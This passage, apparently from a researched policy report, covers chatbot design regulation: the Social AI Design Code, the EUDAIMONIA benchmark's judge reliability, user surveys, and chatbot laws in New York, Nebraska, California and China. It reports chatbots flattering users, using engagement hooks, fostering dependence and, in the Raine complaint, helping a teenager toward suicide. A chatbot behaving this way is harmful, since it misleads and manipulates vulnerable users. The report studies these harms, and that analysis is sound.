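The violation rate also depends on the judge. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rescore the same replies. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 was stricter throughout. It failed Claude Opus 5.5 on 41.2% of checks, compared with 28.5% for the usual judge on the same set. The difference was greatest for engagement hooks, which GPT-5.4 found in 79.3% of the relevant replies and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49.3%. Any legal limit on the violation rate would have to specify which judge to use.

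People agree with the main judge fairly well. In one study of 90 replies, six annotators agreed with it 86.7% of the time and with each other 88.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71 with the judge and 0.76 among the annotators. In a second study, with 20 replies for each rule, two people agreed on whether a reply was flattering 90% of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 70% of the time, a weakness that matters for Iyer's argument. The annotators belonged to the research group, so outsiders might agree less.

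Single verdicts are unstable too. When the team reworded 18 messages without changing their meaning, 21.9% of the verdicts flipped, about equally in each direction. Some might have flipped anyway, because a model's answer varies from one attempt to the next. These flips mostly cancel out over thousands of checks, but one bad reply is weak evidence about a model.

The benchmark also leaves out a lot that the code covers. It can't test notifications or time limits, and it uses only English messages from WildChat's users. It includes none of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, and its filters removed role-play, which is much of what those apps offer. The models receive no instructions besides the message, so their scores may not match finished products' scores. In the Lawfare podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Sullivan called the constant talk about models a distraction,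 because people use products.

A low rate also doesn't mean that a chatbot is good for anyone. A curt or useless reply can pass every check, and the team counted a refusal as a pass. The checks cover behaviours that are supposed to lead to harm, but the Virginia Division of Legislative Services finds little scientific evidence so far that such design features cause emotional harm across the population.

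### Why Iyer wants to ask users

Iyer criticizes social media companies for counting broken rules, which misses harms the rules don't define. The same criticism applies to EUDAIMONIA. For example, writing "nice sweater" to someone breaks no rule, and a moderator who doesn't know the two people's history can't tell whether it is a compliment or the latest taunt, but the recipient usually can. So Iyer would ask users whether someone has bullied them, which he calls imperfect but "a lot closer to ground" than a count of violations.

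Iyer points out that regulators in Australia and Britain already run surveys of this kind. These surveys allow comparisons between companies that define bullying differently, and he wants to hold a platform accountable if its users report twice as much harm as another's. Platforms attract different people, so the comparison needs some care, but no company can improve its result by narrowing its definition.

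The Neely Indices apply this idea using the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel at USC that allows repeated surveys of the same people. For the Neely Center's *Social Media Index*, 1,965 adults reported whether, on each service they used, they had experienced something that affected them negatively, seen content they considered bad for the world, learned something useful, or felt a meaningful connection with others.

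It helps to ask these questions separately because a platform can score high on one and low on another. In the first wave, which the Neely Center dates to March–May 2023, 47.9% had learned something useful on YouTube, but only 8.7% had felt a meaningful connection there. Text messaging ranked highest for connection, at 47.5%. Negative experiences were most common on Nextdoor, at 26.1%, and least common on LinkedIn, at 1.6%. A chatbot that stayed in Iyer's "realm of utility" would presumably have results like YouTube's.

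### What the AI index found

The center has not published that profile for chatbots. *Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences* reports two surveys of American adults. In a small survey in spring 2023, about 10% had used a chatbot, and in a larger survey of 9,936 adults that October, 18% had. The Neely Center counts the October survey as the first wave of its AI index. It appears not to have published any newer results from the index, although Fast wrote in January 2026 that a five-year, $4 million initiative would fund the center's AI and social media indices.

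The October figures are now mainly of historical interest. Two thirds of users had tried a chatbot out of curiosity, 36.8% had used one for work, 5% for social connection and 4% for help with their mental health. Chatbots seemed at least somewhat useful to 83% of users and at least somewhat harmful to 51%.

That 51% isn't the kind of evidence Iyer's argument needs, because people can answer a question about how harmful they "find" AI applications with a general opinion about AI. In their written explanations, most respondents described the applications as not harmful, and those who mentioned harms mainly named lost jobs, cheating at school and false information. In the social media survey, people reported whether something had happened to them, which they know better than a company does. The published AI results also group ChatGPT, Bard, Bing Chat and Claude together, so nobody can use them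 to compare companies.

The best figures on current use come from the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. One in ten used them for emotional support, and fewer for companionship. The Next Web (2026) gives the exact share using chatbots as 49%, with 44% using ChatGPT and 3% using the companion app Character.ai.

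Emotional use seems to have grown a great deal. In 2023, 4% of users, or less than 1% of all adults, sought help with their mental health. Pew's figure for emotional support is one in ten adults, or about a fifth of users. The comparison is rough because "emotional support" is broader than mental health help. But Pew counts people, so its figure is more useful for Iyer's purposes than the 1.9% of ChatGPT use cases that he and Frazier argued about.

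Few people in Pew's survey thought chatbots affected their happiness or relationships, and the most common answer was that they neither helped nor hurt. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* reports more positive results. Of 1,025 Americans surveyed, 79% said AI had a positive influence on their lives overall, and about 4% said it had a negative one.

### What people can't report

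Results like these could hide serious harm to a small group. The MIT Media Lab, working with OpenAI, found that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated among a small number of heavy users, so its effects may not show up in an average. Even Pew's large sample would include only about 150 Character.ai users. A survey aimed at such people can ask better questions. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* describes one in which 24% said they would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters, and 11% said they would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family. These answers suggest attachment but don't show whether it is harmful.

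People also can't easily report what would have happened without the chatbot. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI made people slightly less lonely, but few of them could have worked that out themselves. The researchers still relied on self-reports, but they asked about loneliness rather than AI and compared randomly assigned groups.

Flattery is the hardest case for Iyer's method because a flattered user may simply feel understood, whereas someone who receives a cruel message knows that it hurt. In the experiments published in Science, flattered people became more certain that they were right and more eager to use the same chatbot again. If the Neely Center surveyed them, they might well say that they had learned something useful. A survey of chatbot users would also miss the people they didn't apologize to, who may have a different view.

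EUDAIMONIA is useful alongside surveys because it tests the replies themselves, so it can catch flattery that the user enjoys. But flattery is one of the two rules on which its AI judge agrees least with people. Human readers who aren't being flattered seem to judge flattery better, since the two annotators for each reply nearly always agreed.

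## How could the code become law, and what stands in the way?

The Social AI Design Code is not yet binding. A company could follow it voluntarily, lawyers could rely on it in court, or a legislature could turn its requirements into a statute. The Neely Center reports progress on all three, but outsiders can confirm little of it.

### What influence has the code had?

In January 2026 Fast wrote that companies developing social products, state attorneys general and the Tech Justice Law Project draw on the code. He also wrote that the Young People's Alliance cites the principles in its legislative work and that they have come up in legislative hearings. He doesn't name a company, an attorney general, a bill or a hearing, so readers can't tell whether the code has changed a product or the wording of a law.

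Other sources confirm less. By helping with the code, the attorneys influenced it rather than the other way around, and Huang and colleagues don't claim to have shaped the Nebraska and New York bills they cite. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* credits Gonzalez, Attorney General Letitia James's office and the advocacy group Common Sense Media with developing the New York bill. James's office may be one of those the center informed, but Fast doesn't say so. In her policy brief *From Bans to Recalls*, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein (2026) thanks Iyer for feedback, though she proposes a different approach from his.

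Lawyers could use the code without waiting for a new statute. In many states, someone who sues over a defective design has to show that a safer one was feasible. The code describes a safer design, and the EUDAIMONIA results show that some models already come closer to it than others. Attorneys general usually rely on consumer protection law instead. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. The code's requirement that chatbots be open about not being human seems most relevant to the deception claim.

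### Nebraska and New York

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 939* (2026), or LB939, had much the same structure as the code. Chatbots would have come without "human-like features" by default. Adults who had verified their age could have added them through "explicit unprompted requests", after a warning about the risks, but minors could not have had them. The code leaves open whether downloading a companion app counts as requesting such features, but under LB939 it probably wouldn't have.

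New York's S9051B bans "unsafe AI companion features" for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists the twelve categories of banned features. The ban doesn't cover adults who have passed an age check, so a chatbot may flatter them without being asked, which the code would not allow.

| The code | Nebraska's LB939 | New York's S9051B |
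|---|---|---|
| No new human-like channels unless an adult asks | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |
| No slang, hesitant speech or "we humans" | Only if it would lead a reasonable person to think the chatbot is conveying humanity | Only if it suggests that the chatbot is human or alive |
| Admit to being an AI when asked, and break character if the user shows dependence | Notices at log-on and every 30 minutes when human-like features are on; systems to prevent dependence | No suggestion of being a real or fictional human; no deceiving minors about its nature |
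| No invented personal history | Only if it suggests humanity | Only if it suggests humanity |
| No feelings or beliefs of its own | No emotions or personal desires | No human emotions, personal opinions or emotional appeals |
| No flattery beyond politeness, and no going along with false premises | No excessive praise designed to create attachment or gain an advantage | No flattery or sycophancy |
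| Encourage human relationships | No duty to encourage them, but no emotional relationship with the user | No duty to encourage them, but no claim to a relationship and no encouraging isolation |
| No engagement hooks | No nudges to return for emotional support or companionship | No unsolicited emotional questions; no pursuit of engagement that overrides safety guardrails |
| No excessive notifications or unpredictable rewards | Only nudges to return for support, and intimacy that depends on use or payment | No direct equivalent |
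| Let users set time limits | No equivalent | No equivalent |

Both bills focus on what a chatbot says. They mostly leave out notifications, rewards and time limits, which a regulator could check without reading a conversation.

In some ways New York goes further than the code. It bars chatbots from using personal matters that a minor mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session, so a companion couldn't ask a teenager about an argument they had with a friend the day before. The code has no rule about memory, even though remembering details of someone's life is an obvious way to seem like a friend.

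LB939 never left committee, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as having died on April 17, 2026. The Nebraska Legislature's *Amendments to LB1083* shows that the banking committee proposed replacing the text of another bill, LB1083, with a version of the act. On the day LB939 died, lawmakers added parts of a rival chatbot bill to a third bill, LB525 (FastDemocracy, *LB 1185*, 2026).

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the New York bill passed on June 5, unanimously in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Nebraska's bill would also have let users sue, but Bot Mutiny found no such provision in New York's.

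### California and China

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires much less. According to the Virginia legislative study, JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), the law's main provisions require companion chatbots to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and bar them from sexually explicit conduct with users known to be minors. Minors must also be reminded that the chatbot isn't human and, every three hours, to take a break. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry representatives obtained changes such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games. Several other states have still used SB 243 as a model.

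Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in the same month, objecting that its restrictions were so broad that they might stop minors from using conversational AI at all. In September 2026 he signed a law that, according to Levy, requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. An auditor could use something like EUDAIMONIA for part of the audit.

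China already regulates the relationship between users and chatbots. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of its 2026 measures on human-like AI services. The draft would have prohibited providers from designing services to create dependence or replace social contact. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. These aims are close to Iyer's, but the draft also banned content that endangers national security, which shows that a government can regulate a chatbot's relationships with users and its political content in the same law.

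### Would a statute go out of date?

In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, David Sullivan worries that if a law works as a checklist, a company will remove the features it names and then declare its product safe. His example is the Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed federal law aimed mainly at social media. He doubts that passing it a year or two earlier would have dealt with the problems chatbots now cause for children. Nebraska's bill had a similar weakness, since it would not have applied until January 2028, two years after it was introduced.

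Iyer's reply that psychologists can already name some harmful patterns is a good reason to ban those patterns now, but it doesn't help with tricks nobody has thought of yet. New York's law partly addresses these by letting the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship to those the law covers. This makes the law easier to update but harder for companies to predict. JCOTS proposes instead that Virginia require companies to report risks and incidents, and that the legislature review the results after one year. Either approach needs officials who understand the technology, and JCOTS says Virginia has no agency with that expertise.

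### Who decides what the user wants?

Kevin Frazier complained mainly about AB 1064, which he said would have made AI companions for minors put factual accuracy above the user's values, beliefs or preferences. He said it is sometimes nice to hear that you were right and your sister is being mean, or that Santa is real.

Iyer had just objected to unrequested friendship from chatbots on grounds of user agency. Frazier welcomed the point and used it against the bill, arguing that a user may want reassurance more than accuracy. The agency argument favors Iyer's position when a chatbot's compliments are unwanted and Frazier's when the user asks for them.

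The example of the sister is also very close to what Cheng and colleagues tested, and if reassurance makes someone less willing to make amends, it harms the sister too. Her interests are a reason to limit flattery even when the user enjoys it, but a weaker reason to make a chatbot correct a child about Santa. New York's law has no general requirement that chatbots be factually accurate.

### Are the states over-regulating?

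*AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that states are legislating before they understand the benefits of AI companions. ITIF says companions can offer patient tutoring, company at any hour and a safe place to try out parts of one's personality. It opposes a Minnesota bill that would ban recreational chatbots for minors, because children can get around such bans and those who don't lose the benefits. It also criticizes a "duty of loyalty" in a North Carolina bill, because companies might respond to a vague duty by restricting all users.

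ITIF's position is closer to Iyer's than the title of its paper suggests. ITIF considers both disclosure and limits on unpredictable rewards reasonable, and the code includes them. Design rules also leave the product on the market, so they avoid ITIF's main objection to bans. They disagree mostly about rules on warmth and flattery, which companies can't apply as mechanically as a limit on rewards.

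Industry groups raised more specific objections to the New York bill. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, proposed covering only children under 13, arguing that a 16-year-old researching a school project needs different treatment from a seven-year-old playing games. That would leave out most teenagers, whose sensitivity to social approval is one of the main reasons for a stricter rule. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version covered homework tools and coding assistants. The signed law exempts research and technical assistance tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A general assistant such as ChatGPT seems to fall outside that exemption, though no court or regulator has ruled on it.

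A law limited to products sold as companions would miss general assistants that people come to use as companions. According to the complaint in Raine v. OpenAI, a teenager began using ChatGPT for homework, came to confide in it and eventually asked it for help with suicide.

But broad coverage makes the exact wording more important. New York's list prohibits "flattery or sycophancy" and, unlike the code, makes no allowance for politeness, so a homework tool that congratulates a pupil might break the law. EUDAIMONIA's AI judge often disagreed with people about flattery, so an automated test would be an unreliable basis for a $25,000 penalty.

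### Is a professed feeling protected speech?

The First Amendment is the most serious obstacle. If a law restricts speech because of what it says, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The state then needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored rule, and it usually loses. A law that applies regardless of what is said faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy.

Iyer's rules for social media mostly avoid this problem because officials can enforce them without reading posts. The code's limit on notifications can work the same way. If a law allowed a companion app to send two notifications a day, an inspector would only need to count them. A court might still block such a law. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked California's limits on sending minors social media notifications at night, but he declined to block the same law's restrictions on addictive feeds.

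A ban on expressing emotion is harder to defend because it depends entirely on what the chatbot's words mean, even if we call them a design feature. An inspector has to read them to know that "that breaks my heart" breaks the rule and "that sounds painful" does not.

Bernstein replies that human-like behaviour and sycophancy are functional, not expressive, and that courts have so far "declined to treat AI companion output as protected speech". She cites Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a mother sued after her 14-year-old son's suicide. But the judge's May 2025 ruling left the question open, since she said only that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The judge also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. She let claims about the app's defects go ahead, but not claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties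 agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

Bernstein also relies on a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor. That case supports limits on notifications better than limits on chatbots claiming to have feelings, because a social network's design can be separated from its users' posts. A jury verdict also doesn't settle a constitutional question. In August 2026, JCOTS thought it was too early to say whether anyone would challenge the state chatbot laws on these grounds.

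The best defence of the emotion rule may be that it prevents deception. A company that says its product feels sad is making a false claim about the product, and states have more freedom to regulate misleading commercial statements than other speech. Nebraska's wording suits this argument because it depends on what a reasonable person would believe the chatbot is conveying. The argument is weaker when someone knowingly chats with a fictional character. It is weaker still for New York's ban on personal opinions, which could stop a chatbot from telling a teenager that it prefers one poem to another.

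Limiting the rule to children makes it more likely to survive a court challenge but doesn't guarantee it. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Letting adults opt in also reduces the burden on speech, since they can still have the conversation they want. Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI is easier to defend than any of these bans, because it adds a fact without restricting the rest of the conversation.

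### A recall instead of a code

Bernstein would regulate companions more like drugs and medical devices. Before launching a companion, a company would have to show that the companion has working guardrails, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. An agency such as the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Trade Commission could order a recall of companions already in use. The company might only need to send a software update, as carmakers now do for some defects. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and changes in how people use the product.

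She argues that a company that acts alone in making its product less engaging will lose users to its competitors, so every company needs to face the same minimum standard. Iyer's diagnosis leads to the same conclusion. Her proposal also deals better with Sullivan's objection, since regulators would look at a product's effects instead of having to predict each trick. Chatbots can also change, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, so it makes sense to keep monitoring them after approval.

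Proving that a product is safe in this sense is difficult. Given what Zhao and colleagues found, even an ordinary assistant might fail a strict test of whether it displaces human contact. The code requires less proof and gives engineers clearer instructions. Requiring government approval before a chatbot may talk to the public could also face a stronger First Amendment challenge than a rule about notifications would.

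Bernstein describes existing proposals to ban companions for minors as recalls, because a company could redesign its product and return to the market. This description fits New York's law fairly well, since a chatbot without the listed features remains legal. But a recall normally follows a finding that a particular product is defective, and New York's legislature did not make such a finding about each chatbot the law covers. For children, Iyer's position is close to Bernstein's, since the brief he co-wrote with Ivey and colleagues would also require companies to prove a benefit before wide deployment.

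### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws that his administration considers onerous. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over those laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to act. Fast points out that states also keep other powers, such as product liability law.

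JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because the order makes an exception for child safety. The exception formally applies to the federal legislation that the order calls for officials to propose, and it doesn't guarantee that the task force will leave state child-safety laws alone. Even so, 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026.

Congress could override state laws more directly. The SAFE BOTs Act would require chatbots to tell minors that they aren't human and to suggest a break after three hours, and it would block state laws on the same matters. Courts would have to decide whether that includes New York's ban on flattery. As of August, the bill had only been introduced. The House had passed a broader bill, the KIDS Act, with similar disclosure and break requirements, but no federal chatbot law had been enacted. In late October, Levy still described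 Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

The exception for child safety gives states a reason to leave adults out of their laws, and laws limited to minors are also easier to defend in court. The code's default protections for adults have no comparable political advantage. But JCOTS recommends them for Virginia. Under its proposal, all users would start with a chatbot that flatters less and doesn't imitate a person, and they would need an account to choose a more intimate one.
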